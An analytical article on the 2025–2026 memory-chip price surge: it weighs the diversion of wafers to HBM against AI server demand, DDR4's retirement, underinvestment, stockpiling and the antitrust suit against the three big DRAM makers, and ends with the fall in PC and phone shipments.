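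An older estimate gives an idea of how these losses add up. TrendForce's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024) found that HBM took 60% more wafer area than other DRAM, and that only about 50–60% of it came out usable. If 90% of ordinary DRAM was usable, which is an assumption, the trade ratio was:

1.6 × 0.90 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 2.6

That is slightly below Micron's three, as expected for an earlier generation. Yields have room to improve, which would lower the ratio. An analyst at the industry association SEMI said in February 2026 that the real limit on AI memory was shifting from wafers to yield, packaging and customers' approval, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung touts strong HBM4 response as AI memory race sizzles*. But the ratio has risen because each new generation brings larger chips and a new round of early failures.

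### Moving ten wafers in a hundred

Take a factory that makes DDR5 on 100 wafers a month, and call the memory on one of those wafers a unit. If the factory moves 10 wafers to HBM at a trade ratio of three, it makes 90 units of DDR5 and 3.3 of HBM:

10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3

The world now makes 10 fewer units of DDR5 and 3.3 more of HBM, so total memory output is down 6.7%, from 100 units to 93.3. If each unit of HBM displaced four units of DDR5 instead of three, the gain would be only 2.5 units of HBM.

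The ratio matters most when an order fixes the amount of HBM. To deliver 10 units of HBM, the factory has to give up 30 of DDR5. One of NVIDIA's newest AI processors comes with 288GB of HBM, which uses as much wafer area as 864GB of DDR5, enough for 27 of the 32GB kits whose price Tom's Hardware tracks.

If HBM's share of a fixed number of wafers rises from 20% to 30%, ordinary DRAM goes from 80 wafers in every 100 to 70, a loss of 12.5%, whatever the trade ratio is. The ratio determines how much HBM makers get from the wafers they switch. 卜 argues in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧* that the squeeze on ordinary DRAM could be two to three times as large as the change in HBM's share, but this counts the ratio twice.

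### How much capacity HBM takes

Samsung executive Kim Taewoo said in September 2026 that HBM was taking about 20% of the industry's DRAM wafer capacity and would take nearly 30% in 2027, according to CNA's *Samsung Electronics says HBM to account for nearly 30% of industry DRAM*. Engadget repeats these figures as shares of "DRAM production", which could be misread to mean that a fifth of all DRAM made is HBM. The real share is less than half that, because a wafer of HBM holds much less memory than a wafer of ordinary DRAM.

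DRAMeXchange's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) reports TrendForce's estimates of both shares. The trade ratio in the last column is calculated from those estimates.

| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Implied trade ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

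For 2026, for example, HBM accounts for 22 wafers for every 78 of ordinary DRAM but only 9 bits for every 91, so it takes about 2.9 times as many wafers per bit (22/78 divided by 9/91). The last column is approximate because the percentages are rounded and the wafer shares cover only the three big makers, but it roughly matches Micron's figure.

SK Hynix has gone furthest, devoting about 30% of its DRAM wafers to HBM. Parv Sharma, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Business Today that he expected the share to reach about 40% by 2027. Samsung puts roughly 180,000 wafers a month into HBM, according to industry estimates that 卜 cites, and may reach 250,000 in 2027.

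These are large shares, but the change during 2026 was modest. Ordinary DRAM went from 82% of wafers at the end of 2025 to 78% a year later, a loss of about 5%. Over the same period makers moved to newer production processes that fit more memory on each wafer. In December 2025 Micron expected the industry to ship around 20% more bits in 2026. If it did, and HBM's share of them went from 8% to 9%, the supply of ordinary DRAM grew by about 19%:

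(0.91 × 1.20) ÷ 0.92 ≈ 1.19

Shipments may have grown much less than Micron expected, but even if they rose only 4%, ordinary DRAM would still have grown by about 3%. The makers probably kept increasing their output of ordinary memory, but by less than they would have without HBM. Articles about the shortage often give the impression that they cut this output to make room for HBM.

### What a wafer earns

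The usual reason given for the diversion is profit. In January 2026 S&P Global (2026) wrote that HBM's much higher margins encouraged all the makers to favor it, and Sharma gave Business Today the same reason that summer. A maker short of wafers cares about what each one earns:

revenue per wafer = price per gigabit × gigabits per wafer

At a trade ratio of three, an HBM wafer holds a third as many gigabits as a DDR5 wafer, so HBM has to sell for three times the price per gigabit to bring in the same revenue per wafer.

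TrendForce found that HBM3E cost more than four times as much as DDR5 in the spring of 2025, so a wafer of HBM3E brought in at least a third more than a wafer of DDR5. ZDNet Korea's *메모리 시장 내년까지 HBM 호황 후 3년 조정기 진입* reported an estimate by TechInsights that SK Hynix, the leading HBM seller, made over $4,000 more operating profit per wafer than its rivals that quarter. Given those numbers, a company would have moved as many wafers to HBM as it could sell.

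DDR5 then became so expensive that HBM's profit advantage disappeared. In October 2025, TrendForce predicted that DDR5 would be more profitable than HBM3E from the first quarter of 2026. In June 2026, DRAMeXchange confirmed that 64GB DDR5 server modules had overtaken HBM that quarter in both revenue per wafer and profitability.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same date. TrendForce estimates that HBM sold for an average of $1.67 per gigabit in 2026. DDR5 becomes the better use of a wafer once it sells for more than a third of that, or 56 cents. The contract price of a DDR5 chip for PCs was about 54 cents per gigabit in October 2025 and well over a dollar by January.

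In the autumn of 2026, DRAM averaged $1.90 to $2 per gigabit by Counterpoint's figures, and the firm's research director expected HBM4 to approach $4, TechRadar reports. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 in 2027. The last column below assumes a trade ratio of three throughout.

| Period | HBM price per gigabit | Other DRAM price per gigabit | HBM revenue per wafer, compared with other DRAM |
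|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | over 4 times DDR5 | – | over 133% |
| 2026 | $1.67 | $1.90 | 29% |
| HBM4 at Counterpoint's price | $4.00 | $2.00 | 67% |
| HBM4 at the top of TrendForce's range | $5.50 | $2.00 | 92% |

The $1.90 figure includes HBM, but HBM is too small a share of the total to change the result much. HBM compares even less well with DDR5 chips for PCs, which were priced at $3.00 per gigabit in September. At that price, a wafer of HBM would have earned about a fifth as much as a wafer of DDR5. The gap in profit is probably wider than the gap in revenue, since stacking and testing HBM cost extra.

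So HBM4 at $4 would still earn a third less per wafer than ordinary DRAM at $2, and ordinary DRAM will probably cost more than $2 by then. HBM priced 30% above other DRAM would bring in only 43% as much per wafer, so Engadget's explanation that makers are following the profit from a premium of about 30% is also wrong. The 30% may come from TrendForce's 2025 estimate of the premium for HBM4, which seems to compare new HBM with older HBM.

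HBM fell behind because makers set its prices once a year, while most other DRAM prices change every month or quarter. Talks over 2026 supply began in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, and the early prices were well below those of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Makers later renegotiated some of these contracts. Even so, Counterpoint found that HBM was cheaper in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, as ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports.

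### Why the makers still build HBM

If a wafer of DDR5 earns more than three times as much as a wafer of HBM, it is a bit puzzling that HBM's share of wafers rose in 2026. TrendForce did report in December 2025 that some suppliers were responding to prices by shifting capacity back toward DDR5.

Contracts limited how far the memory makers could go. By that month, Micron had already agreed on the price and volume of all the HBM it would make in 2026. The makers had promised this memory before they knew how much DDR5 would cost.

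That doesn't explain the plans for 2027, which the makers drew up after DDR5 had begun to earn more per wafer than HBM. Higher HBM prices partly explain them. TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise 122% to $3.70 per gigabit, and Samsung reportedly asked for a price in the mid-to-upper $4 range for HBM4, about three times what it charged for HBM3E, according to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027*. But at $3.70 and a trade ratio of three, HBM earns more per wafer only if other DRAM costs less than $1.23 per gigabit. Hardly anyone expects the price to fall that low in 2027.

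The makers also have reasons to keep producing HBM that a comparison of wafers leaves out. AI processors need HBM, and each AI server needs ordinary DRAM as well. If the makers cut the supply of HBM, data centers would install fewer servers and order less of the server memory that has become so profitable. DRAMeXchange expects HBM supply to support demand for server modules and low-power DRAM in this way. The argument is stronger for the industry than for any one company, since a single maker could cut back and leave its rivals to supply the HBM. But the same customers often buy both products, and a supplier would be reluctant to disappoint a buyer like NVIDIA. NVIDIA's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October 2026, mainly because of multi-year memory purchases, according to Sean.

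Leaving the HBM business would also be hard to reverse. According to Business Today, a new memory factory can take 12 to 18 months or longer to reach good yields and win customers' approval, and the delays are worst for advanced products such as HBM. Samsung has just caught up with HBM4 and wants to expand. Chen (2026), in *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027*, reports that market watchers expect it to raise output and prices to overtake SK Hynix. Samsung has already sold all its HBM for 2027.

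The makers may also be wary after past gluts, because DDR5 prices could collapse faster than HBM prices, which are fixed for a year. This is a guess, since none of the companies has published its reasoning.

Ordinary memory now displaces HBM too. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) found that the general DRAM shortage would limit the wafers available for HBM, and that NVIDIA was considering putting less HBM in Rubin Ultra, a processor it plans for 2027. One option is to use eight-layer stacks instead of 12-layer ones. The same number of memory chips would then fill 50% more stacks, so NVIDIA could ship more processors, each with less memory.

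The smaller stacks would cost more per gigabit because each needs its own base die, whose cost doesn't shrink with the number of layers. TrendForce expects eight-layer HBM to be 10–20% more expensive per gigabit, according to 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%*. A stack with two-thirds of the memory would therefore cost about 73–80% as much as the larger one. TrendForce attributes the interest in smaller stacks to scarce HBM and rising costs, not to weaker demand for AI computing.

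### AI's demand for ordinary memory

AI also raises the price of ordinary memory in a way that needs no diversion of wafers. Data centers simply buy more of it.

Much of this demand comes from the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that grows as the conversation gets longer. For every token (a word or piece of a word), it holds two sets of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next word, the model compares the current token with all the earlier keys, which work like labels, and draws information mainly from the values whose keys match best.

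The cache gets large quickly. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128 that stores each number in two bytes. These are plausible figures for a medium-sized model. The cache then takes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes up 33GB of memory. Nine such conversations would not fit in the 288GB of HBM on one of NVIDIA's processors, even if the model took up no space. A service with thousands of users therefore has to move much of this data to ordinary DRAM.

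AI agents make conversations longer. Instead of answering a question and stopping, as a chatbot does, an agent may go through dozens of rounds of planning, using software and checking results, and each round adds to what the model has to keep in memory. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) describes this as a shift from single queries to continuous cycles. TechInsights (2026) adds that servers now handle thousands of sessions at once, and argues that ordinary DDR memory has become one of the main constraints on AI server design.

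Agents also need more CPUs, and each CPU comes with more memory than before. According to IT之家, Counterpoint found that AI systems had gone from four AI processors per CPU to two. It also found that each CPU in NVIDIA's newest rack had 1.5TB of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. A data center that made both changes would need almost six times as much CPU memory for each AI processor. NVIDIA's decision to halve each CPU's low-power DRAM would reduce that to about three times.

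Most of the new orders were for common server parts. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) reports that when cloud providers turned from training models to running them for customers, they began building general-purpose servers as well as AI servers, and bought server modules of every size. In October 2025, TrendForce expected server shipments to grow about 4% in 2026. By July 2026, it had raised its forecast to 17%, according to its *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026).

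Server memory displaces PC and phone memory in the factory, much as HBM does. 聯合新聞網 reports that in late 2026 makers kept moving capacity from phone memory to servers, and that server DRAM was crowding out the newest graphics memory on advanced production lines. The trade ratio here is about one to one, because a server chip takes about as much wafer as a PC chip of the same capacity. Total memory output therefore stays about the same, but less of it reaches laptops and phones. TechRadar reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM sits in personal computers. After a backlash, he said his remarks had been taken out of context.

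Revenue figures confirm that ordinary memory gained more than HBM, whose share of DRAM revenue fell over the year to the third quarter of 2026 even though its own revenue nearly doubled. Counterpoint's published summary doesn't give the share itself, but one can estimate it. Micron put the HBM market at about $35 billion in 2025. TrendForce's estimates imply total DRAM revenue of about $154 billion that year, so HBM brought in about 23% of it. If its share was also 23% in the third quarter of 2025, then a year later it was:

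23% × 2 ÷ 4.69 ≈ 10%

HBM made up 9% of DRAM bits and sold for $1.67 per gigabit, against a DRAM average of $1.90, so it accounted for about 8% of DRAM spending. By the third quarter of 2026, roughly nine-tenths of the money spent on DRAM went to memory other than HBM.

### Which effect was larger

The timing suggests that server demand did more to raise prices than the diversion to HBM. TechInsights estimates that HBM was 4% of all DRAM in 2024, which is about 11% of wafers at a trade ratio of three. By the end of 2025 its share of wafers had risen by about seven percentage points to 18%, compared with a rise of four points during 2026. Yet ordinary DRAM prices were falling at the start of 2025. They rose sharply after the middle of that year, when more AI servers went into use than expected and cloud providers began stockpiling DDR5.

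This doesn't rule out HBM as a partial cause. In early 2025 makers and customers still had memory in stock, which could have hidden the effect of the loss of wafers to HBM for a few months. When the server orders came, the makers had fewer wafers to fill them.

Quantities point the same way. HBM's growth in 2026 cost the ordinary market about 5% of its wafers. How far that would move prices depends on how easily buyers cut back. Suppose that each 10% rise in price leads them to buy 1% less. A loss of 5% then takes five such steps, and prices go up by about 61%:

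1.10⁵ ≈ 1.61

If it takes a 20% price rise to make buyers cut their purchases by the same 1%, prices go up about 2.5-fold. By TrendForce's figures, conventional DRAM prices rose to about 5.3 times their earlier level over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Even if buyers were that reluctant to cut back, something else had to more than double the price.

Buyers may well have been that reluctant. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47% of large cloud providers' capital spending in 2026. The providers kept ordering, although in the first half of the year they and server makers economized a little by putting smaller memory modules in some servers.

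The amount of memory that data centers buy also favors this view. Engadget says AI data centers account for about 70% of the world's DRAM in 2026. That seems too high for AI alone, since TechInsights put AI servers at only 16% of demand in 2024. But if data centers of all kinds take anything close to 70%, they buy several times as much ordinary DRAM as HBM.

An exact split between the two effects isn't possible, partly because either one might have been enough to tip the market into shortage. TrendForce estimated in July that DRAM supply in 2026 would fall only 1–2% short of demand. If HBM's share of wafers had stayed at its 2025 level, the 5% of ordinary capacity saved would have closed that gap, and so would slightly slower growth in server orders. The estimate came after high prices had driven some buyers away, so it understates how much memory people would have bought at the old prices.

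Mint is therefore right that AI is behind much of the rise, but its account fits 2025 better than 2026. It may fit better again in 2027. If HBM goes from 22% to 30% of wafers that year, ordinary DRAM's share of capacity will shrink by about 10%, twice as much as in 2026.

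## Court filings and market history: other explanations for the rise

AI demand fits the surge well from the second half of 2025 onward, but the contract price of the 8Gb DDR4 chip began to climb in April 2025, before the large server orders arrived. The most likely reason is that the big makers were phasing out DDR4.

### The retirement of DDR4

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all announced between April and June 2025 that they would wind down mainstream DDR4. Those dates come from a lawsuit against the three companies, as summarized in Freedom Bunker's *Hawks Flying In Formation* (2026), a repost of an article from the financial blog ZeroHedge.

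An announcement like this can raise prices long before the last chip ships. A company that builds routers around DDR4 can't switch to DDR5 without redesigning them. If it uses 1,000 chips a month and plans to sell the same router for two more years, it has a reason to order up to 24,000 chips while it still can.

Prices moved as this explanation predicts. Between April and October 2025, the price of an 8Gb DDR4 chip roughly quadrupled, while the price of a 16Gb DDR5 chip at most slightly more than doubled. After that, DDR5 rose faster. If server demand had been the only cause, DDR5 should have risen first, because new servers use it.

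The retirement of DDR4 is a poor explanation for the later rise in DDR5 prices, because moving production lines to DDR5 should eventually have made DDR5 more plentiful.

In 2024, before the AI shortage, analysts predicted that DDR3, an older type of memory, would become more expensive because large makers planned to stop supplying it, according to CNews' *Рост цен на память на 700%* (2026). Prices for DDR3 and other old types jumped in the spring of 2026. Little of this memory goes into AI data centers, so AI could have raised its price only indirectly.

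Each maker had its own reason to leave DDR4. In March 2025 the 8Gb chip sold for about 17 cents per gigabit, compared with 25 to 38 cents for DDR5, and Chinese factories were adding to the supply of DDR4. It is harder to explain why the makers didn't return to DDR4 that October, when it had come to cost more than DDR5. Older production processes fit fewer bits on a wafer, which would have reduced the gain from returning, and converting a line back takes time.

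### The factories missing in 2026

The makers also entered the surge with too little capacity, partly because of the slump that preceded it. SK Hynix and Micron cut production about three weeks apart in late 2022, and Samsung followed in 2023, according to Freedom Bunker. The companies described the cuts as inventory management. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call that explanation a pretext. The industry did have excess inventory, however, with 31 weeks of unsold memory in early 2023.

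A maker can restart an idle production line fairly quickly, but building a new factory takes years. Micron's plant in Boise will need about 44 months from the start of construction to its first wafers. At that pace, a factory producing its first wafers in January 2026 would have had to start construction in the spring of 2022. The DRAM market was shrinking that year, so a board could understandably have rejected the project.

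Freedom Bunker asks why nobody broke ground in 2024, "when prices first went vertical". But Micron had already broken ground in 2023, and contract prices were falling by the beginning of 2025. A factory started in early 2024 would in any case have opened in late 2027, too late to affect 2026 prices. A better question is why the makers didn't put more machines into their existing buildings. They say that clean-room space, the dust-free area where chips are made, is limited.

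TrendForce estimated that supply in 2026 would fall only 1–2% short of demand. Slightly more investment a few years earlier would have covered a gap of that size.

Samsung and SK Hynix have since announced plans to invest $590 billion with the backing of the South Korean government, including 800 trillion won on four new factories, according to The Decoder's *Samsung and SK Hynix plan $590 billion chip investment*. These investments won't lower prices in 2026. Samsung also plans to return more money to shareholders for that year than it spends on factories and equipment, so a lack of money isn't limiting its expansion.

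The Chinese maker CXMT is expanding faster for its size. It runs three factories that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month, and its planned factories could take the total past 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). The largest planned factory, in Shanghai, was due to receive its equipment in the second half of 2026 and reach volume production in 2027. CXMT is expanding without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way to print circuits on a wafer, because it lacks the machines.

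Underinvestment therefore explains why supply couldn't catch up once demand jumped, but not why prices started rising sharply in mid-2025. The same factories had made enough chips for prices to fall only a few months before.

### Buying early

When buyers expect a shortage, they order more than they need, which makes the shortage worse. Even a small change in habits matters in a market this tight. If every buyer decided during 2026 to keep one more week of memory in stock, the year's demand would go up by:

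1 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.9%

That is about as large as the whole shortfall TrendForce estimated. The effect is stronger over a single quarter. A company that goes from four weeks of stock to eight has to buy 17 weeks' worth of memory in 13 weeks, or 31% more than it uses. Once it has eight weeks of stock, its orders drop back.

Cloud providers stockpiled in the second half of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, when the American ones bought more DRAM than they could install. TrendForce found that PC makers were also buying ahead in late 2026 because they feared a smaller supply in 2027. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance asked Samsung and SK Hynix for ten-year contracts for server DRAM, according to a Goldman Sachs report that Freedom Bunker cites.

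Early buying can make a price rise much bigger, but something else has to start it. Buyers had little reason to hoard memory in early 2025, when prices were falling. Hoards also can't have been large everywhere, because stocks at large PC makers shrank at the end of that year. Contract prices kept climbing even when distributors sold some of their stock in the spring of 2026.

It is hard to say how much of the surge came from stockpiling, since few buyers publish how much memory they hold. If stockpiling caused much of it, prices could fall quickly once buyers felt sure of their supply.

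### The class action in California

The most serious accusation is that the three makers agreed to keep memory scarce. On June 25, 2026, fourteen consumers and three small PC businesses sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in the US District Court for the Northern District of California (*Garciaguirre v. Samsung Electronics*). They want to represent everyone who bought a device containing conventional DRAM, and are asking for triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

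Their claim rests on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* lists four parallel moves that the plaintiffs allege:

- production cuts between October 2022 and April 2023;
- a coordinated switch to HBM;
- the announcements within three months that DDR4 production would wind down;
- a failure to add capacity despite extraordinary prices.

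The plaintiffs argue that in a competitive market at least one of the three makers would have produced more ordinary memory to win customers, forcing the others to follow or lose them. They say other companies can't step in because a factory costs tens of billions of dollars and US export controls keep the latest equipment from Chinese makers, according to VGC's *Judge throws out RAM makers' attempt to dismiss lawsuit*. CXMT's expansion weakens the point about Chinese makers, though its new factories come too late to have restrained prices in 2026.

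The companies reply that each acted in its own interest, and that similar companies facing the same market will naturally do similar things. In September they asked the court to dismiss the suit as a "repackaged version" of one they had already defeated (Varona, 2026, *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*). Samsung and SK Hynix also stressed that the plaintiffs had no direct evidence of price-fixing and no evidence of private exchanges of information, according to 서.

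Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case on November 14, 2026. The companies had quoted Judge Richard Posner's remark that competitors in concentrated markets watch each other like hawks. Wise answered that the plaintiffs were describing something more like "hawks flying in formation", which hawks don't ordinarily do. The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026) reports that the companies must answer the complaint by December 7 and that the first case management conference is on January 12, 2027.

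The ruling allows the plaintiffs to seek the companies' internal documents, but the court has not found that the companies broke the law. At this stage a US court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether they make an agreement plausible.

### Why acting alike isn't enough

Companies can restrict supply at the same time without any agreement. Suppose that a maker with a third of the market increases its output by 15%, which raises total supply by 5%. Suppose also that buyers respond weakly to price, so that it takes a price change of about 10% to change their purchases by 1%. The price then has to fall by about 38% before they take the extra memory, and the maker's revenue becomes:

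1.15 × 0.62 ≈ 0.71

The maker has lost 29% of its revenue by expanding, even though neither rival reacted. Each of the three makers would do this calculation separately and reach the same answer.

Expansion raises the maker's revenue only if the extra memory lowers the price by less than 13%. Over several years the price may well fall by less than that, because buyers have time to design more memory into phones and servers. The dispute about capacity therefore depends partly on how far ahead each company was looking and how much it feared another glut. Samsung said in late 2025 that it wanted to minimize the risk of oversupply, according to CNews. That statement is consistent with either worry about a slump or membership in a cartel.

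The plaintiffs estimate that by not expanding, the companies gave up hundreds of millions of dollars a year in profit, or perhaps billions. Samsung alone made about $80 billion in operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, so avoiding a small risk of a price collapse would easily be worth giving up that much.

US courts therefore look for "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than independent choice. An example is a step that would be foolish for a company unless it knew its rivals would take it too.

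### Two earlier cases

Buyers sued the same three companies in 2018 over restrictions on supply between 2016 and 2018, but that suit failed for lack of plus factors. Judge Jeffrey White dismissed it in 2020, finding that conspiracy was no more plausible an explanation than parallel strategies by similar businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Samsung and co win antitrust appeal over memory pricing*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the dismissal in March 2022.

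There was no such doubt about an older conspiracy, because Samsung agreed in 2005 to plead guilty to fixing DRAM prices from April 1999 to June 2002, according to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005). According to the charge, competitors met and discussed prices for particular customers, including Dell, Apple and IBM. They agreed on price levels, quoted prices to match, and exchanged sales information to check that everyone had kept to the deal.

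The Department of Justice's *Joint Sentencing Memorandum* put the US sales directly affected by the conspiracy at $1.2 billion, and Samsung's fine was a quarter of that. Hynix, now SK Hynix, paid $185 million and the German maker Infineon $160 million. Four Infineon executives went to prison for four to six months. SlashGear's *Two Companies Make Most Of The Memory Chips Inside Of Our Devices* (2026) reports that the Japanese maker Elpida was fined $84 million and that Micron avoided prosecution through the department's leniency program. A Micron sales manager still pleaded guilty to obstruction for withholding and altering documents that a grand jury had demanded.

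Prosecutors in that case had confessions and evidence of meetings and agreed prices. The current plaintiffs have so far made public only a pattern of behavior. They allege that the companies limited supply, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary caution than agreeing on a price is. The old convictions show that these companies, or their predecessors, were once willing to collude, but they are weak evidence about what different managers did 20 years later.

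### How strong the new evidence is

Judge Wise didn't accept everything in the complaint. According to Freedom Bunker, she set aside the claims about DDR3 because Micron had kept making it, and gave no weight to remarks on investor calls or to meetings at trade conferences. She also agreed that the move to HBM proves nothing by itself, since HBM was more profitable at the time.

The allegation that seems to have impressed her most is that in January 2026 all three companies began giving customers nearly identical questionnaires before selling to them. In a shortage, any supplier might want to check that a customer isn't hoarding or reselling chips, so the vetting itself is unremarkable. The similar wording is harder to explain. One company may have copied another's form after a shared customer passed it on, or the companies may have discussed it. Documents and testimony could settle this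 fairly easily, which makes it one of the more useful claims in the case.

The DDR4 announcements are more ambiguous. Low prices gave all the companies a reason to stop making DDR4, but Wise found that they had not adequately explained why their announcements came in the same quarter. The first announcement may have made it easier for the others to stop, since they could expect to lose fewer customers to a rival still making DDR4. If so, they were following a competitor, which is legal.

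Micron's decision in December 2025 to close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, is weaker evidence about supply. The closure removes a seller from the consumer market, but Micron can still sell the chips to other buyers. Prices had also been rising for months before the decision.

The plaintiffs also say that the makers signed long-term contracts for HBM while Samsung and SK Hynix refused to sign them with large buyers of conventional DRAM. According to CNews, SK Hynix had given an ordinary commercial reason, that it didn't want to be stuck selling below the market price while prices were rising. The refusals, if they happened, didn't last, and by late 2026 agreements with price limits covered almost half of the memory bought.

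Timing is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs, at least for the part of their case that begins in 2022. Reports of the suit give a price increase of about 700%, but over different periods. The period is four years in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing*, three years in Perlman's (2026) *Buyers Defend DRAM Price-Fixing Case Against Chipmakers*, and 18 months in Freedom Bunker's report. If prices rose by about the same amount over the full four years as over the last 18 months, they did not rise overall in the first two and a half years. Similarly, the 8Gb DDR4 chip cost less than half its 2016 price in March 2025, more than two years into the alleged conspiracy.

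The plaintiffs could answer that the cuts first had to clear the glut, and that the agreement became profitable once inventories ran out. That is possible, but the same cuts would have cleared the glut without an agreement.

A conspiracy over conventional DRAM also doesn't explain why flash prices climbed so steeply in the same period. The three companies make flash too, but they have more competitors in that market, including SanDisk and China's YMTC. Demand from data centers explains both increases. However, the evidence made public so far doesn't rule out the possibility that collusion made the DRAM shortage worse.

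### Official investigations

Two official antitrust investigations reported in 2026 involve companies that supply the memory makers. South Korean prosecutors searched the local offices of Montage, Renesas and Rambus on July 15, according to 김 (2026) in *檢, 삼성·SK하이닉스에 반도체 부품 공급하는 ‘몬타지’ 등 압수수색*. The prosecutors suspect the three companies of fixing the price of memory interface chips, which manage the flow of data between a CPU and its memory. Samsung and SK Hynix buy these chips, so they would be the victims of any price fixing.

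Rambus disclosed in April that it had received a grand jury subpoena in a U.S. Justice Department antitrust investigation, according to *Rambus Being Probed By DOJ Antitrust Unit* (Perlman, 2026). Rambus doesn't make DRAM, and the subpoena alone is not evidence that the department is investigating the companies that do.

Even if the suppliers did overcharge, this could explain very little of the surge. Micron's total cost of producing memory was only about 13% of its revenue in the summer of 2026, and interface chips can account for only part of that cost.

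## Sales and official statistics: what dearer memory did to buyers

PC and phone makers shipped about a fifth fewer devices in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Expensive memory was a large part of the reason. Customers' PC purchases fell less than shipments, though, because shops and distributors had stocked up before prices rose.

### Fewer PCs, partly because shops had stocked up

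The research firm IDC counted 62.7 million PCs shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, down 20.1% from 78.5 million a year earlier (Lilly, *PC Shipments Plunge 20% Amid Warning The Worst Is Yet To Come*, 2026). Omdia, a rival firm, counted 58.1 million, down 21.2% (*Global PC Shipments Fall 21% in 3Q26 as Pull-Forward Demand Subsides*, 2026). Revisions can shift these percentages by a few points. IDC (2025) originally counted 75.9 million for the third quarter of 2025, which would make the fall 17%.

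Shipments are what makers send to shops, distributors and direct customers, so they can fall a lot even when shoppers buy the same amount. Suppose a distributor sells 100 laptops every quarter. It buys 115 in the spring because prices are about to rise, then only 85 in the summer. The maker's shipments fall 26%, although sales to shoppers haven't changed.

The PC market usually does better in the third quarter than in the second, but in 2026 it did 9.1% worse. IDC's research director Jitesh Ubrani attributed the reversal to early buying. IDC also blamed continuing supply problems, higher prices and a weaker economy, according to ITHome's *IDC：尽管 PC 市场困境持续，但相应产品价格仍将维持高位且远高于去年同期水平* (2026), which does not break down the decline by cause.

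IDC's numbers allow a rough estimate of the part played by early buying. A laptop that shipped in June instead of August counts once in the six-month total either way, so adding the two quarters cancels out that shift. IDC now puts the second-quarter fall at 3.8%, which implies about 69.0 million PCs against 71.7 million a year earlier:

(69.0 + 62.7) ÷ (71.7 + 78.5) ≈ 0.88

Shipments over the six months therefore fell about 12%. Lenovo, HP and Dell, whose steep declines IDC links to early stocking, shipped 23% to 31% fewer PCs, while all the other makers together shipped about 13% fewer, close to the six-month figure. Early buying may explain a little over a third of the 20.1% fall. This is only a guess, because other makers' customers stocked up too, and by the third quarter prices were higher and shoppers were probably cutting back more.

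The rest reflects a mixture of price, supply and the economy. Omdia reports that retailers' average prices rose by double-digit percentages while their sales fell. This is stronger evidence than any shipment count that shoppers resisted the higher prices. But shortages of processors and graphics cards also made it harder to build PCs, and some makers began cutting production.

At first, higher prices more than made up for falling shipments, and PC revenue rose in the second quarter, according to *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026). That became much harder with shipments down 20.1%, because the average PC would have to cost 25% more just to keep revenue flat.

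### Phones: the cheap end of the market

Smartphone shipments fell 22.0% from a year earlier to 255.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC, the largest year-on-year drop it has recorded in any quarter (IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026)). Counterpoint Research estimated a 20% fall, to the lowest third-quarter level since 2012 (The Indian Express' *Global smartphone shipments record worst third quarter in 14 years* (2026)). Omdia also reported a 20% fall, to 254.7 million (*Global Smartphone Shipments Fell 20% in 3Q26* (2026)). IDC's and Omdia's 2026 figures are nearly the same, so most of the difference between their percentages comes from different estimates of 2025 shipments.

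By IDC's figures, Samsung and Apple together shipped 5% fewer phones, while all other makers shipped 32% fewer. The others accounted for 66 million of the 72 million drop in shipments.

Those other makers sell more cheap phones, and the same increase in memory costs is a far larger share of a cheap phone's price. An extra $40 is 27% of the price of a $150 phone but 4% of the price of a $1,000 one. Expensive phones contain more memory, but usually not seven times as much. Omdia found the steepest fall in Africa, at 39%, and reports that some buyers in poorer countries went back to basic phones without apps.

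Phone prices had risen around 20% worldwide so far in 2026, according to Counterpoint's estimate in The New Indian Express' *Global smartphone shipments fall 20% in Q3, lowest level since 2012* (2026). Reduced supply caused part of the 20% fall in third-quarter shipments. Makers cut production, dropped unprofitable models and left some markets, and Omdia says that in Africa they held back shipments although people still wanted phones.

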